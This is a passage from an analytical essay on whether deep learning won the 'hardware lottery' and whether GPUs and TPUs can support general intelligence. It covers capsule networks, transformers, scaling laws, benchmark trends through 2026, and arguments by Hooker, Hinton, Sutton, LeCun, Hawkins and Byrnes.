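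A carefully written program could avoid much of this by keeping the votes on the chip, but writing one is hard. Software for accelerators relies on a small set of kernels, routines that specialists have tuned for common operations. Barham and Isard tried tools that generate new kernels automatically. After an hour of searching, the kernel generated for an ordinary convolution was still eight times slower than it should have been. One tool beat a hand-written GPU routine after about 17 minutes, but a whole network needs many routines. The easiest and fastest solution was to build the capsules out of existing kernels, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

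*How to Accelerate Capsule Convolutions in Capsule Networks* reports a roughly fourfold speed-up from reorganizing the small multiplications for the GPU, so some of the handicap came from software. This is consistent with Hooker's argument, because her definition covers software too. But it matters for the claim that the chips are a dead end, because programmers can write a better kernel without replacing the chip.

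Capsules also had problems that hardware could not have caused. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, trained 121 versions of the 2017 design and did not find the hierarchy of parts and wholes that it was supposed to learn. In the middle layers of one five-layer network, the capsules' votes followed nearly the same route whatever the picture showed. That network had 16 capsules in each layer before the last, but on average only about 7 in the third layer and 6 in the fourth were still active after training. The error signal that should have trained the others shrank to almost nothing as it passed back through the layers.

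Mitterreiter and colleagues also report that the best capsule network reached 60% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while the best conventional networks reached about 90%. The main attraction of capsules, their robustness, is also in doubt. In *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network*, Gu, Tresp and Hu (2021) compared the two designs component by component and concluded that capsule networks are no more robust.

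A defender of capsules could fairly reply that deep networks once had shrinking error signals too, and that researchers solved the problem because they could run thousands of quick experiments. Mitterreiter and colleagues also tested only one way of building capsules. Still, capsules are the most famous idea to have lost the hardware lottery, and they look both slow and flawed. They show that hardware can make an unusual idea hard to test, but they aren't an example of hardware holding back a better one.

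### Why the transformer suited the hardware

Before 2017, the standard network for translating text was recurrent, meaning that it read one word at a time and kept a running summary. If $e_t$ represents the word at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the summary after reading it, then

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1},\, e_t)$$

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a tutorial, explains that a chip can compute all the $e_t$ at once but can't start on $h_3$ until it has finished $h_2$. Training time therefore grows in proportion to the length of the text, however many processors are available.

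Processing many sentences in parallel helps a recurrent network only up to a point. With 64 sentences, each step multiplies the weight matrix by 64 vectors. If the chip has to read the matrix from main memory at every step, it does about 64 operations per byte, far below the 295 that an H100 needs to keep its arithmetic units busy. A transformer can process all the tokens in a sentence together, so 64 sentences of 50 tokens each form a single matrix with 3,200 rows.

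*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, abandons recurrence partly because it "precludes parallelization within training examples". The paper adds that memory limits how many long sequences a chip can process at once. Attention takes more arithmetic because it compares every position with every other, but a chip can make all the comparisons at the same time. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million such pairs, and a text of 2,000 has four million.

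The transformer's designers chose it partly because it suited their chips, as the selection claim would predict, but they also had reasons that didn't depend on the chips. In the blog post *Transformer*, Uszkoreit (2017), one of the designers, calls it "a much better fit for modern machine learning hardware" and says that it trained up to ten times faster. He also reports that it translated better and needed less computation to train. He attributes part of the improvement to the short path between distant words. To work out what "bank" means in "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river", a recurrent network has to carry information through every word between "bank" and "river", while attention links the two in one step.

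The transformer probably had to suit the hardware to succeed, but two further facts indicate that this wasn't enough. It beat recurrent networks even though Google and Baidu already used them for translation in 2017 and had put a great deal of engineering into them. It also beat earlier convolutional translation models, which, like the transformer, are easy to run in parallel.

This evidence covers only translation in 2017. We can't infer from it how good recurrent networks would be today if they had since received as much money and research effort as transformers.

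### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg (2025) update the argument in *All in on MatMul?*, an essay for the blog of SIGARCH, a professional society for computer architects. Both work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity. They observe that researchers now translate almost every problem into a chain of matrix multiplications ("matmuls") because this lets them use decades of software and chip design. But nobody has shown that every aspect of intelligence fits this form neatly, so the field may be relying on a single approach, and one weakness in it could stall everyone.

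An accelerator can run programs that aren't chains of matrix multiplications, but it runs them slowly. The worry is that researchers may not bother to try ideas that need such programs.

Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg also present the opposite view, that deep learning won on merit because it kept improving when people gave it more computation. If so, it makes sense for everyone to work on the same kind of chip, since every improvement helps the whole field. They credit accelerators with making the deep learning revolution possible, and they want designers to keep them but make them more general, as NVIDIA did when it made graphics chips programmable. They suggest that a chip is too specialized if it can't adapt to new methods as they appear.

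In *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), independent researcher Jaeho Seol argues that the brain uses differently built regions for different jobs, while AI uses the transformer for nearly everything. He compares the transformer to the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, and thinks the field adopted transformers for vision and hearing because they were convenient to run on GPUs. The Vision Transformer, for instance, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and treats them like words in a sentence. It needed much more training data than convolutional networks did to reach competitive results, because those networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

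But convolutional networks run very well on GPUs, including AlexNet, whose success in 2012 began the deep learning boom. So poor hardware fit can't explain why many researchers moved from convolution to transformers for images, although the convenience of using one design for everything might. Seol proposes a system of specialized modules instead, including a convolutional one for vision and a transformer for memory. GPUs already run both, so much of his complaint is about how people design networks, and he could test a good part of his proposal on existing chips.

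Seol also concedes that the hardware lottery doesn't prove that the alternatives were better. This is the main gap in the selection claim. The loop explains how an inferior idea could win, but it would also help a superior idea win, so we can't tell from the dominance of matrix multiplication which happened.

### Hardware that followed the algorithms

Research has also shaped hardware. Google designed the first TPU for neural networks that its products were going to use anyway, and NVIDIA added tensor cores after deep learning had succeeded on ordinary GPUs.

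Low-precision arithmetic is an even clearer case. A multiplier for 8-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 32-bit numbers, and the data take a quarter of the space. Chip designers could use the smaller formats only because, as Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg point out, AI methods turned out to tolerate reduced precision.

One of Hooker's examples is pruning, which deletes individual weights that a network can do without. It brought little benefit on the chips available in 2020. She expected chip designers to fix this within a few generations of hardware, and the first chips that partly supported networks with many zeros were already on sale.

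These examples refute the simple claim that hardware determines which methods succeed and researchers follow. They are weaker evidence against the loop, because in every case engineers adapted the hardware to a method that had already succeeded. Pruning got hardware support because it reduces the computation that deep networks need. If a method had no users, nobody would have requested hardware support for it.

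### Telling luck from merit

Hooker admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, but some kinds of evidence can help.

Researchers can compare designs by how much they learn from a given number of examples or arithmetic operations, instead of by training time or cost. A design that suits the hardware poorly runs each operation more slowly but doesn't need more of them. If a less successful design learns more by this measure and is worse only in training time, hardware is probably the reason it lost. In 2017 the transformer did better on both measures, at least in translation. The comparison is imperfect because more people will also have worked on improving a popular design.

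Even a slow design can be tested on a small scale, and an advantage that grows with network size would be a good reason to build better software or chips for it. Capsule networks showed the opposite trend. They matched the best results on simple images of handwritten digits, with fewer weights than comparable networks, but fell behind on larger and more varied image collections.

The best evidence would come from changing the hardware and seeing whether the ranking of research ideas changes. Neural networks rose in the ranking when GPUs arrived, so it is worth testing whether spiking, sparse or newer recurrent designs would do the same with suitable chips and software.

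A large enough algorithmic advantage can outweigh poorly suited hardware. If a design runs each operation ten times slower on a GPU but needs a thousand times fewer operations, it is still a hundred times faster. Yazdanbakhsh and Wassenberg estimate that the k-d tree, a way of organizing data so that a program can find similar items without checking all of them, brought a speed-up comparable to the 30,000-fold improvement in hardware between the 1980s and 2020. An algorithm that good would be hard to miss on almost any chip. Poorly suited hardware is more likely to make researchers overlook ideas with a modest advantage, or ideas whose advantage appears only in experiments too large for anyone to fund.

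Even if deep learning succeeded because it suited the available hardware, it may still reach general intelligence, only later or at greater expense than a better idea would have. Showing that it is a dead end would require separate evidence that the methods accelerators favour will stall. Hooker doesn't claim to have that evidence. She writes that brains differ enough from deep networks to make it risky to treat deep networks as the only way forward, but explicitly says she isn't trying to prove that they are the wrong way.

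If progress in deep learning stalled, researchers would have a strong incentive to try other approaches, but switching could be slow. Hooker expects funding to remain the obstacle for chips with no immediate commercial use, and she cites lead times of 10 to 20 years for hardware based on new materials. A rival approach that runs even tolerably on a GPU has a much easier start, because its supporters can show that it works before anyone builds a chip for it.

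## The case that more computation raises ability whatever the resemblance to brains

People who expect GPUs and TPUs to be good enough for general intelligence usually answer the worry that progress will stall by pointing to the past. AI systems have become more capable for decades as computation got cheaper, and most of their designers gave little thought to whether the systems worked like brains.

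### The bitter lesson

The best-known version of this argument comes from Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards). *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that use more computation eventually perform best, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling price of computation. If the supply of computation were fixed, researchers could improve a program only by building in what people know about the problem. As computation gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes the carefully built one within a few years.

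Sutton gives four cases. The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 ran a massive, deep search on special hardware, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. In Go, search also won once programs could do enough of it, helped by learning from games they played against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs containing hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers used to write detectors for edges and shapes, until deep networks learned better ones from examples.

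Chess is the clearest case of a program succeeding without resembling a brain, because no person searches that way. In the other three fields, neural networks eventually won, and they are more like brains than the hand-written rules they replaced. So Sutton's cases are good evidence against building people's ideas about a problem into a program, but much weaker evidence against building machines that work like brains. A neuromorphic engineer could accept the whole essay and add that the brain is a general learning machine that does a great deal of computation.

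The lesson also depends on computation continuing to get cheaper, which physical limits may prevent. Sutton himself has since doubted that language models are a good example of the lesson.

### What scaling laws measure

In his essay, Sutton doesn't say how much ability a given amount of computation produces. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tried to measure something close to this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, then measured the loss on text the models had not seen. For a language model, the loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-3}$, or about 5%.

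A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the model's size, its data or its training computation. For computation $C$, divided in the best way between a larger model and more data, Kaplan and colleagues found

$$L \propto C^{-0.050}$$

Ten times as much computation cuts the loss by about 11%, since $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$. A loss of 3 would fall to about 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to about 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million ($2^{20}$) times as much computation.

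A small drop in average loss can hide a large change in ability, because the average covers all tokens. Suppose a text contains "4,817 × 263 =" followed by the answer. A model has to be able to multiply to predict the digits reliably. Such tokens are rare, so learning to multiply improves the model's average loss by very little. The formula can't be used to predict which abilities the next 11% will bring.

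The trend's regularity impressed researchers. The trend held over about eight orders of magnitude of computation, and the network's exact design had little effect. Kaplan and colleagues found that the losses of a wide network with 6 layers and a narrow one with 48 differed by less than 3%.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) also tested LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network that was common before the transformer. An LSTM predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as a transformer with the same number of weights, but it did worse on later tokens. Because the models were matched by number of weights, the LSTM's slowness on GPUs can't explain the gap. This is evidence that the transformer replaced recurrent networks partly because it predicted text better, at least compared with the recurrent networks of 2020.

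Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trend must flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly, though they had not yet seen any sign of it.

### The correction of 2022

A company with more chips has to choose between training a larger model and training on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of the increase on size. With ten times the computation, they would make the model about 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but both trained on 300 billion tokens.

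Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training tokens. The constant $E$ represents the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The next term is the penalty for having too few weights, and the last is the penalty for too little training. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per weight per token, so $C \approx 6ND$. The best split follows in three steps:

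1. For a fixed $C$, the lowest loss comes where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost training would cost. This happens when $\alpha A / N^{\alpha} = \beta B / D^{\beta}$, so $N^{\alpha}$ is proportional to $D^{\beta}$.
2. Replacing $D$ with $C/6N$ makes $N^{\alpha+\beta}$ proportional to $C^{\beta}$.
3. Hence $N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are about equal, $N$ grows as the square root of $C$, and so does $D$.

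Three estimation methods gave exponents for $N$ between 0.46 and 0.50, whereas Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. With ten times the computation, then, model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the earlier result partly to its smaller models and partly to how Kaplan's team measured short training runs. The team had read the loss partway through longer runs, before the training schedule had reduced the step size, which made short runs look worse than they were.

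To test the new formula, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much computation as Gopher, but with a quarter of the weights and more than four times the data. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0%. It did better in 51 subjects but worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic, so a lower loss doesn't improve every ability.

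Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this was a single comparison at large scale. They also saw a slight bend in the trend at high levels of computation. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructs their data and disputes their confidence intervals, one of which ran only from 0.454 to 0.455. All three of their methods support increasing model size and data together, so that advice doesn't depend on the disputed interval.

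The best-known scaling law was therefore a poor practical guide for two years, even though its main trend held. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats such laws as local empirical models rather than universal theorems, because their slopes can differ between settings. No conclusion about general intelligence follows directly from these laws.

The corrected formula also implies that very large models need enormous amounts of text. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with 10 trillion weights should train on about 216 trillion tokens, some 150 times as many as Chinchilla used. A shortage of good text could therefore slow progress even if chips were free, and a brain-like chip running the same training method would need the same text.

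### The record up to late 2026

Loss is hard to relate to anything people care about, so researchers also track scores on tests. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Epoch's page on the model lists its score as 167. No point on the scale marks general intelligence, so the scores show that models have improved but not how much further they would have to go to reach it.

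The rise got faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models and about 14 among reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dates the acceleration to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

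ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the set in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents each game to the model and carries out its moves. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the higher score. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with other models, and isn't claiming that Astra is AGI.

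Both scores came from the same trained network, so the 37-point gap between them came from the ordinary software around it. A network may therefore seem to lack an ability only because of how someone connected it to the task.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6%, but on a revised version with 43 problems, which Epoch released after correcting errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can't explain most of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, and the best model at launch had failed every one of them, it would still have solved fewer than one in ten of the sound ones.

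METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4 at about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, with the figure doubling every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. It has too few longer tasks to show whether the trend has continued since then. Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs.

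Other results are weaker. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench in July, a test in which AI systems play a complex board game and try to improve from their own attempts. The results suggest that they struggle to learn from experience. If AGI requires every ability, high scores elsewhere can't make up for this weakness.

### How much of the rise came from computation

AI systems running on accelerators became far more capable in three and a half years, which is strong evidence against the prediction that they would stall by 2024 or 2025. It is much harder to say how much of the improvement came from more computation, because companies also changed their data, their training methods and how they used the finished models over the same period.

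Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less training computation than GPT-4.5, which came out five months earlier. Yet GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. At the pace of ordinary language models, a gain of that size would have taken about two years.

The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar pair of models, V3 and then R1, less than four weeks apart. It made R1, a reasoning model, by giving the base version of V3 further training in reasoning. R1 scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3.

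A supporter of scaling can reply that reasoning also takes computation. A model uses about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token it produces. If it writes 9,900 tokens of working before a 100-token answer, it uses about 100 times as much computation as it would by answering at once. Reinforcement learning also needs a lot of computation, because the model has to produce many attempts for each thing it learns. On this view, computation still drives ability, but companies now use more of it after the initial training on text.

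I think the reply is partly right, but extra tokens aren't useful by themselves. A model from 2022 told to write ten thousand words of working would mostly have strayed from the problem. Researchers first had to find a training method that made the extra computation useful. This fits what Sutton wrote about general methods, but not the cruder idea that anyone could have reached the same results by buying more GPUs.

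For the leading closed models of 2026, outsiders can't separate the causes, because there seem to be no public estimates of how much computation went into training them. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pre-training (the initial training on large amounts of text), reinforcement learning and alignment, without dividing the credit. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. That is a company's claim about its own product, and a lower cost per task doesn't show how much computation went into training. But if the claim is accurate, ability rose while the computation needed to run the model probably fell.

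In an assessment of Anthropic dated 5 November 2026, which the website Globaia summarizes, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computation or data over the following 12 months. The estimate is subjective, and METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times while making it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

### Hooker's case against scaling

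Sara Hooker, who coined the term "hardware lottery", is a well-known critic of the belief that scaling up reliably produces better models. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) writes that computer scientists have debated for decades whether bigger is always better. In her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training computation and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast.

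Her main evidence is that small models now often beat much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, an investor's commentary on the essay, adds that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of entries on a public leaderboard. He also reports her objection that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss, not how well a model will do at the tasks people want it for.

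The objection about loss is sound, as Chinchilla's worse results in formal logic illustrate. The comparisons of size are less damaging than they look, because a model with fewer weights can still be trained with more computation. AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, points out that companies have been making models smaller but training them for longer. A small model is cheaper to run, so a company that expects many users has good reason to train it well past the point Hoffmann and colleagues would recommend. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their ratio of about 20 tokens per weight as best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed amount of computation.

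Llama 3 8B and Falcon 180B show how much this matters. Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens, and Falcon's developers trained theirs on about 3.5 trillion. At 6 operations per weight per token, that makes

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 7 \times 10^{23}$$

operations for Llama and about $4 \times 10^{24}$ for Falcon. Falcon has more than 22 times as many weights but used only about five times as much computation. Hooker's point survives, since the model with less computation still did better, but the gap is much smaller. On Epoch AI's index, Llama scores 116 and Falcon 112, and their ranges of uncertainty overlap.

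Her examples also compare models from different teams and dates. A fairer test of scale is to compare models that one company made in the same way at about the same time. Alibaba released six sizes of a programming model, Qwen2.5-Coder, between September and November 2024. The scores on Epoch's index rise at every step:

| Weights (billions) | Index score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87 |
| 1.5 | 102 |
| 3 | 107 |
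| 7 | 113 |
| 14 | 116 |
| 32 | 119 |

Tripling the size of the smallest model raised the score by 15 points, and more than doubling the size of the 14-billion-parameter model raised it by 3. Neighbouring scores are too uncertain to conclude much from any single step, but the whole series is hard to explain unless larger models do better with the same recipe. The series also shows diminishing returns, at least on this scale.

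A better recipe can outweigh a large difference in size. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, scored 129 in July 2024. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion, scored 131 eight months later. Each score is within the other's range of uncertainty, so Gemma 3 roughly matched the larger model with a fifteenth of the weights. Scale still contributed, because Google trained Gemma 3 partly to imitate a larger model. Some of the computation behind a good small model may have gone into training the larger model it imitates.

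Before Hooker's essay appeared, Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl wrote in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024) that it was premature to declare the death of model scaling. They were responding to industry insiders such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had called the 2010s the age of scaling and said that the field was looking for the next thing. The results of 2025 and 2026 are consistent with both views, because progress continued but much of it came from a new way of training and using models.

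Hooker's criticism partly weakens the claim that GPUs are a dead end, although it is sometimes taken as support for it. The small models that beat large ones run on GPUs too. If better methods keep reducing the computation that a given ability needs, general intelligence on accelerators will also need less computation, which weakens the cost claim. Her argument is a stronger objection to the belief that more chips will be enough without new ideas. That makes the selection claim more important, because if progress depends on ideas, it matters which ones the hardware discourages people from trying.

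### Copies that pool what they learn

Sutton and the scaling researchers treat the difference between accelerators and brains as unimportant, while Geoffrey Hinton argues that it is an advantage in one respect.

A digital chip keeps its calculations exact, so the same weights produce the same network on any suitable machine. Each brain, by contrast, learns to use the peculiarities of its own neurons, so its connection strengths would be useless in another brain. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, extends this to analog chips that learn to exploit the quirks of their own circuits. He calls such computation mortal because the knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. An analog computer can pass on its knowledge only by having another imitate its outputs, which is slow, as teaching is between people.

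Thousands of identical digital networks can study different data and then share the results. Suppose there are $K$ copies with the same weights, and copy $k$ works out from its own data that the weights should move in the direction $-g_k$. The copies average these corrections, and each makes the same change:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k$$

Identical copies of a model can train on different data and share what they learn. They stay identical, and each learns something from data that only the others saw. Accelerators train large models in much this way. In a passage that Claremont McKenna College quotes, Hinton says this is why a chatbot can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

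A rough calculation shows the difference in speed. A model with a trillion weights of 2 bytes each contains $2 \times 10^{12}$ bytes, or $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. A network link that carries 100 billion bytes a second could copy it in 20 seconds. Linguists put the information rate of speech at about 39 bits a second, and at that rate reading out the same number of bits would take

$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{39} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{11} \text{ seconds}$$

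or about 13,000 years.

The calculation exaggerates the advantage in several ways. Not all the stored bits are useful knowledge, and a network can usually do nearly as well with its weights stored less precisely. Listeners also know a great deal already, so a short sentence can have large effects. "The bridge is closed" takes a second or two to say and can change the plans of everyone who hears it. People can also share knowledge with many others at once, as when millions read the same book.

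Pooling also brings diminishing returns. When copies average their corrections, the effect is the same as training one network on a larger batch. Kaplan and colleagues found that the number of training steps needed to reach a given loss follows

$$S = S_{\min}\left(1 + \frac{B_{\text{crit}}}{B}\right)$$

where $B$ is the number of tokens in a batch and $B_{\text{crit}}$ is a critical size. At the critical size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps. With ten times as many copies it takes 1.1 times the minimum, which saves 45% of the steps but uses 5.5 times as much data and computation. For their largest models, the critical size was 1 to 2 million tokens near the end of training, or one to two thousand copies reading a thousand tokens each. It grows as the loss falls, so better models can use more copies, but even for them a million copies would not learn a million times as fast.

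Most chatbots also don't pool what they learn from conversations, because their weights stay fixed during use. Developers may later train a new version on some of those conversations, but that is much slower than the continuous sharing that Hinton's argument seems to imply.

Exact copying requires circuits that behave identically, and these use far more power than a brain's 20 watts. Hinton takes this power use seriously enough that he proposed mortal computers himself. *We will see a completely new type of computer*, a press report on one of his talks, describes his idea of cheap, low-power analog machines that manufacturers could grow rather than build precisely. He expected these to work alongside digital computers, which would still handle tasks such as keeping track of bank accounts.

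His argument compares digital machines with analog ones, so it doesn't favour GPUs over every brain-like chip. Engineers can copy the weights of a digital neuromorphic chip, such as Intel's Loihi or IBM's TrueNorth, to another of the same kind, so these chips could share what they learned as easily as GPUs do.

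## The case that the learning method, not the chip, falls short

Several prominent researchers who think today's AI is heading for a dead end object to how the networks learn, not to GPUs. Sublime (2024) points out in *The AI Race* that DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players of the video game StarCraft II but could initially play only on maps it knew, while even weak human players can cope with a new map. He attributes this limitation to deep neural networks themselves and considers them poor candidates for AGI.

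Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun, Jeff Hawkins and Steven Byrnes each name something they think today's models lack. Even if all four are right, the argument against GPUs and TPUs fails if what is missing would run well on those chips.

### Sutton: learning from experience

Richard Sutton, whose "bitter lesson" supporters of scaling often cite, expects something better to replace language models. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. An agent that learns from experience acts, sees the result and adjusts. It needs a goal, because without one no result is better than another. A language model in ordinary use gets no such feedback, and an unexpected event doesn't change it.

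Patel objected that companies already use reinforcement learning to give language models goals, and that these models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case, because a program can work out the consequences of assumptions by calculation but has to learn how the physical world behaves. Patel also asked why a language model couldn't be the starting point for learning from experience. Sutton granted that nothing rules this out in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it, and more scalable methods overtake them.

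The history of computer Go supports him. Sublime recounts that AlphaGo learned from 160,000 human games before practising against itself, while its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger. But AlphaGo Zero needed about 200 million games, which Sublime equates to nearly 45,000 years of human play. It could play that many because Go is easy to simulate. Nobody can simulate an office or a kitchen as easily and accurately, so learning from human text first may help much more there.

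AlphaGo Zero ran on TPUs, so learning from experience doesn't require a new kind of chip. But accelerators are poorly suited to one part of Sutton's proposal, that an agent should learn continually from a single stream of sensations, actions and rewards. If the agent updates its weights at every step, the chip has to read and rewrite whole matrices to process one vector, which leaves its arithmetic units idle nearly all the time. Running many copies that share their experience would solve the problem, as long as the copies can act in parallel.

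### LeCun and Hawkins: models of the world

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, thinks AI needs a world model, which predicts how a situation will develop and what an action would change. Predicting every pixel of a video wastes computation on details nobody can foresee, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. LeCun's design therefore converts its input into a more abstract description and predicts the next description. A system built this way could choose between plans by predicting their outcomes.

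The essayist Scott Alexander (2026) notes in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that LeCun thinks the first AGI may still come from deep learning, but not from language models. LeCun's world models are neural networks that learn by backpropagation, and researchers at Meta have trained several on GPUs, so the chip isn't the obstacle for him.

Hawkins, who founded the brain-research company Numenta, departs further from deep learning. He thinks the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, contains many thousands of small columns, each of which learns its own models of objects by tracking how sensations change as the body moves. When several fingers touch a cup, several columns each get partial evidence and identify it together by something like a vote. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, writes software based on this theory for ordinary computers.

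Thousands of small models, each following its own sensor, don't combine naturally into one large matrix multiplication. If Hawkins is right, his approach could have the same disadvantage on GPUs as capsule networks did.

### Byrnes: an algorithm nobody has found

Steven Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera and a physicist by training, predicts in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models will never lead to superintelligence, however much they are scaled up or trained further. He expects superintelligence to come from a different learning algorithm, similar to the brain's, which he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

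Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex. It consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, starting from random connections. The genome is too small to hold a long list of specialized tricks, and evolution had little time to add any after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet humans with this same brain design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savannah. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do what the cortex does.

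A small genome is evidence that the brain's learning algorithm has a short description, but a short program can still take an enormous amount of computation to run. Byrnes therefore needs a separate argument about how much computation the algorithm requires.

### How he arrives at one gaming card

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes puts a 75% probability on the following claim. A few years after people learn to build an AI as capable as John von Neumann, one gaming PC with an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU will be able to run it at human speed. He reasons as follows:

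1. The brain has about $10^{14}$ synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 spikes a second, which makes $10^{13}$ to $10^{14}$ signals a second.
2. Each signal takes about one arithmetic operation to reproduce. The researcher Joe Carlsmith, whose estimate Byrnes adapts, allows for up to 100. Byrnes chooses 1 partly because one account of what synapses and dendrites do comes down to simple logic.
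3. The brain therefore does at most about $10^{14}$ operations a second, and the RTX 4090 can do $8.3 \times 10^{13}$.

Byrnes considers this figure generous, because a programmer who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly instead of simulating neurons. A laptop takes far longer to multiply two numbers if it has to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication. In a real example he gives from video games, one programmer struggled to emulate a Super Nintendo exactly on a 3-gigahertz PC, although the console ran at about 3 megahertz. In the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had run less exact emulators that played the same games. Byrnes thinks that writing the brain's algorithm directly could reduce the computation needed by a factor of 100, but he says he gives no justification for that number.

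He also needs the AI's knowledge to fit on the card. He guessed that GPT-3 could be compressed to 100 gigabytes and still hold 100 times as much knowledge of things like vocabulary and celebrities as any person. By that guess, a person holds about 1 gigabyte of such knowledge. If a tenth of the cortex stores it, the whole cortex stores about 10 gigabytes. The card can read 1,000 gigabytes a second, so it could read all of that 100 times a second.

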